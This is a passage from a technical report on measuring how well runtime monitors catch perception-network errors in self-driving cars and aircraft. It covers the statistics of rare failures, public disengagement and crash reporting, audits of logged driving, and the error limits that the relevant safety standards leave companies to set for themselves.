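For a monitor that uses the same camera as the network, a positive covariance seems more likely. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why even separately written programs tend to fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure suggests that the input is hard and that the other program is more likely to fail too. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that far more failures coincided than independence would predict.

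Popov and Strigini show that the covariance doesn't disappear just because a checker is simpler than the program it checks and does a different job. Engineers tend to accept checkers as good practice for those two reasons, though they have argued about redundant programs for decades. The formula also implies that a monitor's miss rate is defined only for a given network and mix of inputs. For example, the runway monitor that checks internal features missed a larger share of errors under strong noise than under strong brightening.

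Improving the network can therefore make the whole system less safe. For example, a network might fail 100 times in a million runs, with the monitor missing 10 of these failures. Retraining might reduce the failures to 40 but double the number the monitor misses to 20.

Popov and Strigini apply the same reasoning to tests in which engineers inject faults. If the faults come from cosmic rays, stronger radiation of the same kind produces more faults without changing the mix, so the measured miss rate should carry over to normal operation. No such argument exists for design faults, because injected faults may have nothing in common with real ones. A perception network's errors are closer to design faults. Artificial noise or rain is useful for finding a monitor's weaknesses, but applying the resulting miss rate to normal operation requires a separate argument that real errors resemble the artificial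 ones.

### Why ultra-low rates are out of reach

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, starts from a typical aviation requirement, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ in a 10-hour mission, which is one failure in about $10^{10}$ hours. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

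They then show that redundancy replaces the problem of measuring a very low failure rate with the problem of showing that failures are independent. Suppose three programs vote, each fails once in a million runs, and each runs once a second. If the failures are independent, the system fails with a probability of about $10^{-8}$ in an hour. Without that assumption, the probability could be anything from 0 to about $10^{-2}$. Testing can't settle whether the failures are independent. If each program fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably show no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the programs were independent would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. The same mistake is possible with a network and its monitor.

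Littlewood and Strigini put the limit in terms of what an observer may believe. For one who starts without any opinion, the probability that a system survives another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without a failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A system that has run for some time without failure has only a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. Similarly, a monitor that has caught 2,995 hazards in a row has about an even chance of catching all of the next 2,995. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 10 hours a day and meeting one hazard per 28 hours of driving, would meet that many in a little over a week.

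*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, contains the best-known calculation for cars. The United States has 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. To measure the rate to within 20%, the same 100 cars would need to record 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

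These results are sound, but they concern very rare harm. Kalra and Paddock note that a few million miles could be enough to test claims about injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths. A large test programme could also show a miss rate of 0.001 per hazard, but not a rate of one in a million, which takes 3 million hazards. Testing alone therefore cannot show that a monitored system almost never causes harm, but it could support a moderate claim about the monitor.

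### Adding what engineers knew before the test

Rules such as $3/n$ ignore everything except the test results. Strigini raises this objection to Kalra and Paddock in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, arguing that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that give some confidence before testing. Bayesian statistics can include such confidence as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test. But *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) points out that with few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and that engineers can rarely justify a complete one.

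Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the miss rate is at most $\varepsilon$. Among all the priors that fit this statement, the method then uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. After $n$ hazards without a miss, the confidence that the miss rate is at most $b$ is at least

$$C=\frac{a(1-\varepsilon)^n}{a(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-a)(1-b)^n}$$

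where $a$ is the prior confidence. In the worst case, a monitor that meets the stricter target only just meets it, and one that doesn't is only just worse than the claim. The table gives the number of hazards needed for 95% confidence in a limit of 0.001, if the stricter target is 0.0001.

| Prior confidence in a miss rate of at most 0.0001 | Hazards needed, no misses |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
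| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, an assessor who is already 95% sure needs no test, so the claim is only as good as the earlier evidence. That evidence deserves suspicion, because Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong.

One miss increases the number of hazards needed far more here than under the rule of three. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence and also assumes that no monitor can have a miss rate below one in a million, the number rises from 830 to about 7,700. If the assumed minimum is one in a billion, it rises to about 14,600. The lower minimum requires more hazards because, under the most sceptical prior, a good monitor would almost never miss, so the miss is strong evidence that this monitor isn't a good one.

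Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper shows that it also matters whether the log records the kind of error. An assessor who knows only that one error occurred can regain 95% confidence after enough further error-free decisions, but may never regain it if the log records that error as a miss. This is because the assumed minimum applies to all errors together, so it allows for a good monitor that makes only false alarms, and a single miss rules that monitor out. Setting separate minimums for misses and false alarms makes recovery possible again, but in one of the paper's examples it takes about 1,000 times as many decisions as one would calculate without knowing the kind of error. Even a careful assessor can therefore become overconfident when the log doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms.

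A more basic weakness is the assumption that outcomes are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, add a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report from this line of work that small departures from independence can change the result significantly. In an example from the 2026 paper, the assessor has some doubt about independence, and confidence first rises as error-free decisions accumulate, then falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes may only mean that the car has stayed in easy conditions. Tests in different conditions might help, but more kilometres on the same sunny road would not.

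### Extrapolating from late alarms

Extreme-value methods use near misses to estimate how often real misses occur. In a hypothetical example, a monitor catches all 1,000 hazards, and the engineers record the spare time for each, which is the lead time minus the 1.5 seconds the car needs to stop. A miss is a spare time below zero. In 50 cases the spare time is under one second, with an average of 0.8 seconds. The engineers fit a curve to these 50 values and extend it to zero to estimate the miss rate.

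The usual curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, has a shape parameter $\xi$ that determines how quickly the tail thins out. With $\xi=0$, the estimated miss rate is 0.034%, about a ninth of the 0.3% that the rule of three supports. With the same average, the estimate is 0.087% for $\xi=0.2$ and 0.0006% for $\xi=-0.2$. The highest estimate is more than 100 times the lowest, but fifty values are too few to tell the three shapes apart.

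The method also assumes that a miss is an extreme case of a late alarm. This may hold for a score that climbs steadily as a hazard approaches. The assumption fails if the monitor raises no alarm for a different reason, as probably happened with the runway monitor under strong noise. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that engineers can extrapolate from lighter loads because a bridge fails when the load gets too high, but that software in general fails on particular combinations of events that need not be extreme in any measurable way. Extreme-value estimates are therefore most useful for comparing how much warning time two monitors give, and are weak evidence for a very low miss rate.

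### Evidence from earlier versions

Developers often retrain networks and adjust monitors, and earlier test results may not apply to the new version. If an assessor is 95% confident that the old version met the limit and 90% confident that the new one is no worse, the chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the new version meets the limit. The 90% figure is the harder one to justify. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that only a long run without failures can rule this out. Running the new version on recordings of old hazards is a useful check, but some of those hazards were the old network's errors, and the new network may fail in other situations.

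A good record over many versions helps less than one might expect. If $n$ earlier versions all met their target, an observer who began without an opinion should expect the next one to meet it with probability

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Ten successes give 92%. Using this as the prior confidence in the earlier example would cut the test to 607 hazards. But someone must first have shown that all ten versions had miss rates of at most 0.0001, which requires testing each on about 30,000 hazards.

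Repairing misses as they turn up also brings less and less improvement, because testing finds the most frequent faults first and the rest take longer to find. In one command-and-control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

A company can also put the system into service in stages, a policy that Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper calls "confidence bootstrapping". Each stage is short enough that, given the evidence so far, a failure during it is unlikely. By the formula for an observer without prior opinion, a monitor that has caught 2,995 hazards has a 95% chance of catching the next 157. Twenty cars driving 10 hours a day would meet that many in about three weeks, and if the monitor misses none, the next stage can be about 5% longer. Doubling the evidence takes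 14 such stages, and the chance of a miss along the way is still about 50%. But a miss would probably come while only a few cars were on the road, and the company could stop before it added more.

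## What do disengagement reports and fallback logs show about monitors?

A company that adds cars in stages has to notice its monitor's misses, but a miss leaves no alarm in the log. The best-known public evidence comes from disengagements, in which a self-driving car leaves autonomous mode because something has gone wrong or seems about to. California began requiring companies to report disengagements in 2014 and replaced those reports with several narrower ones in April 2026. Neither kind of report is enough to calculate a monitor's false-alarm or miss rate, because neither shows whether the monitored condition had failed. Operators can estimate both rates from their own logs if they also check drives that seemed uneventful.

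### Who starts a disengagement

The old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered disengagements that happened either because a failure in the technology was detected or because the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. A detected failure is an alarm, and a driver's takeover without an alarm may be a miss. Companies also had to report whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started each disengagement.

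| Who ended autonomous driving | If the monitored condition had failed | If the condition still held |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Correct alarm, possibly too late | False alarm |
| Safety driver, without an alarm | Miss, unless a timely alarm was about to come | No monitor error |
| Remote operator, after the car asked for help | Correct alarm, possibly too late | False alarm |
| Remote operator, unprompted | Miss, unless a timely alarm was about to come | No monitor error |
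| Passenger | Miss, unless a timely alarm was about to come | No monitor error |
| Nobody | Miss | Correct silence |

An evaluator needs to know the size of the perception error at that moment to choose between the two columns, but the reports omit it. They also omit the monitor's score and what would have happened without the takeover. The last row covers nearly all driving but produces no entry in the reports.

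### Reading entries that name perception

The last disengagement reports cover more than 9 million test miles from December 2024 to November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Waymo reported 174 disengagements. A study cited in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) attributed about 17% of earlier disengagements across companies to perception. If the same share applied to Waymo, perception would account for about 30 of its 174 disengagements.

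Entries in disengagement reports can be very brief. Waymo gave "perception discrepancy" as the cause of 16 of its 63 disengagements in 2017, according to The Robot Report. If the safety driver started 25 of 30 disengagements and the car started five, entries this brief would be compatible with any recall from 0 to 100%, not just five in 30. The monitor may have caught every violation if the driver reacted only to harmless errors, since it was then right to stay silent. Its recall would be 0% if all 25 were misses and all five alarms were false.

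Some perception errors may also be missing from the 30. The largest category in the study was prediction, at 24%, followed by planning at 21%. If the network places a neighbouring car half a metre too close, the software may wrongly predict that the car is changing lanes, and the entry may list only the prediction error. The U.S. Department of Transportation notes that the descriptions were too limited to identify root causes.

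### California's rules since April 2026

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the state dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. The rule's actual text was narrower, but The Robot Report pointed out about the 2023 reports that companies decided for themselves what counted as a disengagement.

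The new rules, set out in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* and *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), require the following reports. "Deployment" means operation outside the testing programme, such as a commercial robotaxi service.

| Report | Which vehicles | What a company reports | Possible evidence about a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Testing with a safety driver; deployed cars that need a person ready to take over | Takeovers in response to a malfunction | Correct alarms and misses, mixed together |
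| Immobilizations | Driverless testing and deployment | Stopped cars that needed someone to intervene | Long fallbacks |
| Braking events | All testing | Hard braking on faster roads | Some false alarms |
| Collisions | All | Crashes that meet the federal criteria | Some hazardous misses |
| Miles travelled | All | Distance driven | How much driving the counts cover |

Monthly reporting for test vehicles began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports for deployed vehicles were due by 30 September.

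For takeovers, the new rules are in some ways less useful than the old ones. Companies must give the time, place and cause in the system-failure report, but they no longer have to state who started the takeover, which was the best clue for separating alarms from misses. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) has nine codes for causes, including software, hardware and weather, but none for perception. Companies may also interpret "malfunction" differently. A network that fails to detect a pedestrian in low sun may be running as programmed, so one company might report the takeover while another leaves it out.

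The braking report comes closest to a public count of false alarms. A company must report an event if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, loses at least 3 metres per second, and is on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more. The report includes the type of object that triggered the braking, which can be "no recognized object". Such an entry could be a false alarm or a correct response to something the network couldn't classify. The object type also reflects only what the car's system detected, so if the network detects a pedestrian where there is none, the company may record a needless stop as braking for a pedestrian.

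Many needless slowdowns don't meet these criteria. For example, some of the Teslas in the federal inquiry lost 10 miles an hour in one second, an average deceleration of about 4.5 metres per second squared. A full emergency stop on a street with a 30-mile-an-hour limit doesn't count either. Evaluators also can't calculate a rate per mile for the events that do count, because companies don't break down their reported mileage by speed limit.

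### Federal crash reports

Companies must also report crashes under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025. The order applies if a self-driving or driver-assistance system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a crash still counts if a monitor handed control to the driver ten seconds before impact. Companies have five days to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving systems, the same deadline applies if any vehicle was towed away. Companies report less serious self-driving crashes, such as those with more than $1,000 of expected property damage, monthly.

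A car can be "involved" without touching anything, for example if its braking contributes to a collision between other vehicles. The data may therefore include crashes caused by false alarms as well as by misses. But companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was within its ODD, and the written account of the crash. Without the first two, an evaluator can't tell which version of a monitor was running or whether an ODD monitor should have raised an alarm. Any mention of an alarm would most likely be in the written account.

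The crash data have also had more basic errors. NHTSA notes on its results page that companies had reported some driver-assistance systems as self-driving systems and vice versa. Even if every entry were correct, the data would omit misses that don't end in a crash. The order also doesn't require companies to report how far their fleets drive.

### Why miles per disengagement can't rank monitors

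Critics and companies have often divided test miles by disengagements. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go...* does this for three companies, using the last annual reports.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

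The differences are too large to be due to chance, but they don't show which company has the best monitor or the best car. The California DMV states that the reports are not designed for comparing companies and leave out driving under deployment permits. Waymo's commercial rides are therefore absent, and its test miles may include more new software or difficult streets. A company that tells its drivers to take over before every roadworks site will also have more disengagements than one that lets the car try to drive through.

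Nuro's average distance between disengagements fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, treats this drop as a sign that the technology isn't ready. That may be true, but harder routes or a new monitor with a lower alarm threshold could also have caused it.

In an example with invented numbers, two identical cars each drive a million miles, and the network in each has 100 dangerous failures. One car's monitor never raises an alarm, while the other's catches 95 of the failures and raises 200 false alarms. In both cars, the safety driver notices 80% of the failures that come without an alarm.

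| Per million miles | Silent monitor | Working monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 0 | 95 |
| Driver takeovers without an alarm | 80 | 4 |
| False alarms | 0 | 200 |
| Total disengagements | 80 | 299 |
| Miles per disengagement | 12,500 | 3,344 |
| Failures nobody noticed | 20 | 1 |

Judged by miles per disengagement, the silent monitor looks almost four times as good, although it leaves 20 times as many failures unnoticed. Its apparent advantage would grow if the driver stopped paying attention, because fewer takeovers would mean more miles per disengagement.

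### Replaying takeovers in simulation

Companies have much better data than they publish. Their fallback logs can contain the camera images, the monitor's scores and the car's movements before and after each takeover. In counterfactual replay, engineers use these logs to simulate what would have happened if nobody had intervened.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles an hour towards a pedestrian. No alarm has sounded, and the driver brakes 2.5 seconds before the car would reach the pedestrian. The car needs 1.5 seconds to stop, so the monitor had one more second to raise a timely alarm. Engineers start the simulation at the moment of the takeover, remove the driver's braking and let the software continue. If an alarm comes within that second, the takeover was not a miss. If the alarm comes later or not at all and the car hits the pedestrian, it was a hazardous miss. If the detector finds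 the pedestrian and the car brakes by itself in time, no alarm was needed to prevent harm.

The best-known public example is Waymo's 2020 report on 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix. Waymo listed 47 collisions and minor contacts. Of these, 18 actually happened and 29 occurred only in simulations of what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over, so counting only real contacts would have left out more than half of the total. However, Waymo was assessing the whole car, and a simulated contact is a monitor miss only if a condition being monitored had failed and the monitor did not raise an alarm in time.

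Replay is less reliable the longer it runs. A pedestrian may have kept walking because the real car braked, and might have jumped back if it hadn't, so the simulation needs a model of how people react. To test the monitor, the simulation also has to produce camera images from positions the car never reached. A simpler replay that gives the planner a list of nearby objects can show whether the car would have crashed, but not whether a camera monitor would have raised an alarm.

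A company that is allowed to omit every takeover its simulator classifies as harmless also has an incentive to rely on a simulator that underestimates risk. The California DMV now requires companies to report system failures regardless of what their simulations predict.

### Running a monitor silently

Replays start from takeovers, so they can't reveal a miss that nobody noticed. They also provide little information about a new monitor that hasn't yet been in control. Engineers can run such a monitor silently, with the car recording its scores and alarms but not acting on them. A safety driver or an existing monitor still protects the car.

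The main advantage of running a new monitor passively is that the drive continues after each alarm. If the monitor raises an alarm at a shadow and the car then drives safely past it, engineers can see that the shadow was harmless. An active monitor would have stopped the car and left them to guess. Later images also help show what was in earlier ones. A pedestrian who was a blur at 60 m may be unmistakable at 10 m, and software can trace the person's position back to the earlier frames and measure the network's error there.

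The existing monitor's protection can bias the results for a new monitor. If the existing monitor stops the car before the new one can raise an alarm, engineers should count the case as neither a miss nor a success. The fairest approach is to replay these cases or report them separately, because leaving them all out would remove the hazards that the existing monitor detects best.

Engineers can use silent running to measure how often alarms start in ordinary driving, but they still need closed-loop tests to measure how much the fallbacks worsen driving.

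### Auditing drives without alarms

To estimate the miss rate, engineers have to review driving in which the monitor raised no alarm. Reviewing all of it is usually too expensive, so they check a random sample and correct for the sampling rate.

In an example with invented numbers, a monitor runs silently for about 2,800 hours, which the engineers divide into a million ten-second windows. The monitor flags 2,000 windows. The engineers review all of these and find that the perception error exceeded its bound in 600, so the other 1,400 were false alarms. They then spend about 28 hours reviewing a random 1% of the 998,000 windows without an alarm and find three violations.

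Without a correction, the miss rate seems to be 3 out of 603, or 0.5%. But each violation in the sample represents about 100 in the full log, so the monitor probably missed around 300. The miss rate is therefore

$$\frac{3/0.01}{3/0.01+600}=\frac{300}{900}=33\%$$

The estimate is rough because a count of three has a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 8.8. The true miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 9% to 59%, but even 9% is far above 0.5%.

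Engineers can get a more precise estimate by reviewing more of the windows in which misses are likely. They divide the windows into groups, choose a sampling rate for each group and correct each count separately. In the same example, the result might be as follows:

| Windows without an alarm | Number | Share reviewed | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver took over | 100 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
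| Rain, low sun or a score just below the threshold | 47,900 | 10% | 18 | 180 |
| All others | 950,000 | 1% | 1 | 100 |
| Total | 998,000 | 1.4% | 39 | 300 |

The estimated miss rate is again 33%, with a standard error of about 110 misses, compared with about 140 for a purely random sample of the same size. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the single violation in ordinary conditions, so it would make sense to review more windows from those conditions next. The table also shows that takeovers alone can be misleading, since an engineer who looked only at them would count 20 misses and calculate a miss rate of 3%.

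Reviewers' mistakes can substantially distort the estimate of misses. If they wrongly mark one good window in 1,000 as a violation, the 1% sample will contain about ten such mistakes, which the correction scales up to 1,000 misses that never happened. If they overlook a fifth of the real violations, the estimate is a fifth too low. A second person should therefore check every violation found, and the engineers should mix some known violations into the sample to see how many the reviewers catch.

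The audit also depends on what the cars save. If a car keeps its images only after an alarm or a takeover, nobody can look for misses that weren't followed by a takeover. To find those, the company has to save images from a random sample of ordinary driving from the start.

### Comparing two detectors

A second detector can reduce the amount of viewing. For example, engineers could run a slow but accurate lidar program on the recordings overnight and see which violations it finds. If it finds $n_2$ violations and the monitor had flagged $m$ of them, the monitor's miss rate is approximately

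$$1-\frac{m}{n_2}$$

Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching and marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose the monitor from the audit example caught 600 of 900 violations, and the lidar program finds 450 of the same 900. If the two are independent, the monitor will also have caught 300 of those 450, and the estimated miss rate is the correct 33%.

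But if fog affects both the camera and the lidar, the two detectors will tend to miss the same violations. They might then both catch 400 violations instead of 300, and the estimated miss rate would fall to 11%, even though the monitor had missed just as many. Reviewing every case in which the detectors disagree would not correct the estimate, because 250 of the 900 violations would have triggered neither. Engineers would still need to audit a random sample of the windows in which neither triggered.

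## What do safety standards require of perception monitors?

Safety standards don't specify an acceptable miss rate for a perception monitor. The four documents most relevant to learned perception leave each company to derive and justify its own limits. An audit can establish that a monitor's miss rate is 33% or 2%, but not which rate would be acceptable.

Three of the documents concern road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually cited as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards that arise without a component failure. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, covers the safety argument for vehicles that drive without human supervision. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers a vehicle's AI components. The fourth document is a concept paper on machine learning from the European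 Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

| Document | Current version | Status | Limit on a monitor's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | First edition, June 2022, due for revision | Voluntary | None; the company sets its own risk criterion |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | Voluntary | None, and no acceptable level of risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024, due for revision | Voluntary | None; the company derives its own requirements |
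| EASA concept paper | Issue 02, March 2024; Issue 03 proposed in June 2026 | Guidance, not law | None; aviation's general risk limits apply |

A voluntary standard can become legally binding if a regulation or contract refers to it. The full texts of the two ISO documents cost 227 Swiss francs each. Their scope and contents lists and the definitions in ISO 21448 are public, but these show only the approach, not the detailed requirements.

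### Hazards without a broken part

ISO 26262, the older standard, deals with faults such as a dead sensor. ISO 21448 complements it by covering hazards that arise even when every component works as designed, as when a network overlooks a pedestrian in low sun. ISO calls such a weakness in the network a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it, here the low sun, a triggering condition.

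ISO (2022) also distinguishes a single-point insufficiency, which can cause hazardous behaviour by itself, from a multiple-point one, which does so only together with another insufficiency. Adding a monitor can turn a failure to detect a pedestrian from a single-point problem into a multiple-point one, because the monitor must also fail before harm occurs. ISO gives the example of a highway assistant with a driver-monitoring camera. Harm occurs only if one triggering condition sends the car along a wrong path and another prevents the camera from detecting that the driver is inattentive. A perception monitor gives less protection than this example suggests if a single condition, such as low sun, causes both the network's error and the monitor's failure to detect it.

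A false alarm can create a hazard on its own. One of ISO's examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. A company that follows the standard therefore has to look for conditions that cause needless braking as well as those that cause misses.

The definitions also cover the fallback, which can follow a component failure, the detection of a functional insufficiency, or the detection of potentially hazardous behaviour. ISO's examples of causes include ice on a sensor and leaving the ODD. A monitor is an obvious way to detect such conditions, but the definitions don't require any particular kind.

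The company specifies an acceptance criterion to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then chooses validation targets, which are test results that would show the vehicle meets the criterion. ISO's examples use placeholders for the values, such as one accident per X km, or no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of Y hours.

The criterion can also be qualitative. ISO suggests comparing an unwanted lane-keeping intervention with a gust of wind from the side. A company could similarly defend gentle false-alarm braking by comparing it with slowdowns that following drivers handle every day. That comparison would justify the strength of each slowdown but not its frequency, since even a mild gust would be intolerable if it came every minute.

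### Safety cases and performance indicators

UL 4600 requires a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Hodge and colleagues explain that engineers start with the safety requirements for the whole system, work out how each learned component could contribute to a hazard, and derive the component's requirements from that.

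ANSI/UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the standard gives criteria for assessing a safety case but doesn't dictate what the case looks like. UL describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, so a company can't treat compliance as proof that its vehicle is safe.

For monitors, the most useful idea associated with UL 4600 is the safety performance indicator (SPI), a measurement with a threshold that is attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may be false and engineers have to re-examine it. An assumption monitor checks a condition while the car is driving, whereas an SPI can check whether the safety argument still holds over months and across a fleet.

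In a hypothetical example, a safety case assumes that the perception error exceeds its bound at most once per 1,000 hours on average. A fleet that drives 20,000 hours a month should then average no more than 20 violations a month, and the engineers set the SPI's threshold at 30. If violations are independent, the monthly count will exceed 30 in only about 1% of months when the true average is 20, and in over 90% of months when it is 40.

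This works only if the engineers can count all the violations, including those the monitor misses. Suppose they count only the violations it flags. If violations rise from 20 to 40 while the monitor goes from catching all of them to missing half, the count stays at 20 even though both the network and the monitor have deteriorated. The count therefore has to come from a source other than the monitor, such as an audit of randomly chosen drives.

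Engineers could set similar indicators for false alarms per hour, the lead time of correct alarms, and the wait for a remote operator. Waymo added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals after the San Francisco outage, which comes close to the last of these.

UL 4600 assumes that the vehicle needs no human supervision. If an alarm triggers a handover to a driver, the standard generally covers the car's part in the handover, but it does not cover the driver's vigilance or ability to take over. An assessor using only UL 4600 therefore couldn't assume that the driver would prevent harm after a late alarm.

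*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for self-driving cars, and uses UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap. The scope of ISO 21448 does include fully automated cars, but this doesn't contradict the paper, because a standard can apply to a car without covering everything its safety depends on.

### Requirements for the AI components

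ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, which needs less consensus than a full international standard. It covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI components, with a focus on machine learning. ISO listed it for revision in February 2026, little more than a year after publication.

The final draft, which ISO put to a vote in August 2024, has sections on deriving requirements for supervised learning, metrics and the design of thresholds, and architectural measures. These topics apply to both the perception network and any monitor that is itself a neural network, such as the one in the taxiing example. A company that adds a learned monitor must therefore examine the data and errors of a second AI component.

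Deriving a requirement for such a monitor is difficult. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser can measure the distance to both but can't tell them apart well enough, and stopping for every object would make the car much less useful. The system therefore needs a camera and a neural network. Even without a direct rule for the monitor to check, engineers can set a limit on how often it may miss the network's errors.

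### From a risk target to a monitor's limits

To find these limits, engineers can divide the risk permitted for the whole vehicle among its causes and work back to the monitor. Let $\lambda_H$ be the hourly rate of violations that would injure someone if no alarm came, $q$ the share of these that the monitor misses, and $r$ the share of timely alarms after which the fallback fails. Let $\lambda_F$ be the hourly rate of false alarms and $c$ the share of needless stops that injure someone. The limits are

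$$\lambda_H\,\big[q+(1-q)\,r\big]\le B_M \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_F\,c\le B_F$$

where $B_M$ and $B_F$ are the hourly risks permitted for undetected or unprevented perception failures and for needless stops. All the numbers in the following table are invented.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Injury collisions permitted for the whole car | 1 in 25,000 hours (a million km at 40 km an hour) |
| Share for perception failures, $B_M$ | 10%, or 1 in 250,000 hours |
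| Violations of the error bound | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| Violations that would injure someone without an alarm | 20%, so $\lambda_H$ is 1 in 5,000 hours |
| Share of these that may still end in injury | 2% |
| Timely alarms after which the fallback fails, $r$ | 0.5% |
| **Permitted miss rate, $q$** | **1.5%** |
| Share for needless stops, $B_F$ | 5%, or 1 in 500,000 hours |
| Needless stops that injure someone, $c$ | 1 in 100,000 |
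| **Permitted false alarms, $\lambda_F$** | **1 in 5 hours** |

By the rule of three, the engineers would need about 200 dangerous violations without a miss to support the first limit. The earlier monitor's rate of 1.2 false alarms an hour is six times the second limit. If each false alarm takes the car out of service for two minutes, one every five hours uses up only 0.7% of its operating time, so safety sets a stricter limit here than availability would.

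Meeting both limits is hard. If the monitor classifies each second separately and false alarms last one second, it can flag at most one harmless second in 18,000. In the bell-curve model, a monitor whose average score is four standard deviations higher for hazards than for harmless seconds would catch only about 55% of hazards at that limit. Catching 98.5% would require a difference of about six standard deviations. The company could instead improve the network or choose a gentler fallback, which would injure fewer people and so permit more false alarms.

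The permitted miss rate also depends strongly on the network. If violations occur once in 500 hours instead of once in 1,000, the permitted miss rate falls from 1.5% to 0.5%. At one violation in 250 hours, it reaches zero because fallback failures alone use up the allowance. A software update or a new city could therefore make a monitor inadequate even if its miss rate stayed the same.

### Aviation's probability limits

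The car company in this example chose its own risk target. For large aeroplanes, certification guidance sets the permitted probability of a failure condition according to its severity. The limits per flight hour are about $10^{-5}$ for a major condition, $10^{-7}$ for a hazardous one and $10^{-9}$ for a catastrophic one. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition.

Suppose an authority classifies running off the taxiway as hazardous, and the network makes an error that would cause this once in 1,000 flight hours. The monitor and the fallback together may then fail on at most one in 10,000 of these errors, compared with one in 50 for the car. Even with a perfect fallback, the monitor would have to catch about 30,000 dangerous errors without a miss to support that limit by testing alone. If the authority classified running off the taxiway as catastrophic, the number would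 be about three million.

But aviation applies these limits differently to different kinds of fault. Engineers calculate failure probabilities for equipment that breaks at random. For ordinary software, they base the rigor of the development process on how severe a failure would be, and they don't assign the code a failure rate. A neural network is software, but testing can measure how often it errs in given conditions, so neither approach fits it neatly.

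EASA hasn't yet settled how to treat such networks. It describes Issue 02 of its concept paper as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance, though applicants can use it to prepare for approval. Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work with them, and its use cases include a visual landing aid and an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing. Proposed Issue 03 adds advanced automation, in which the person may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) invited comments on the proposal until 12 August.

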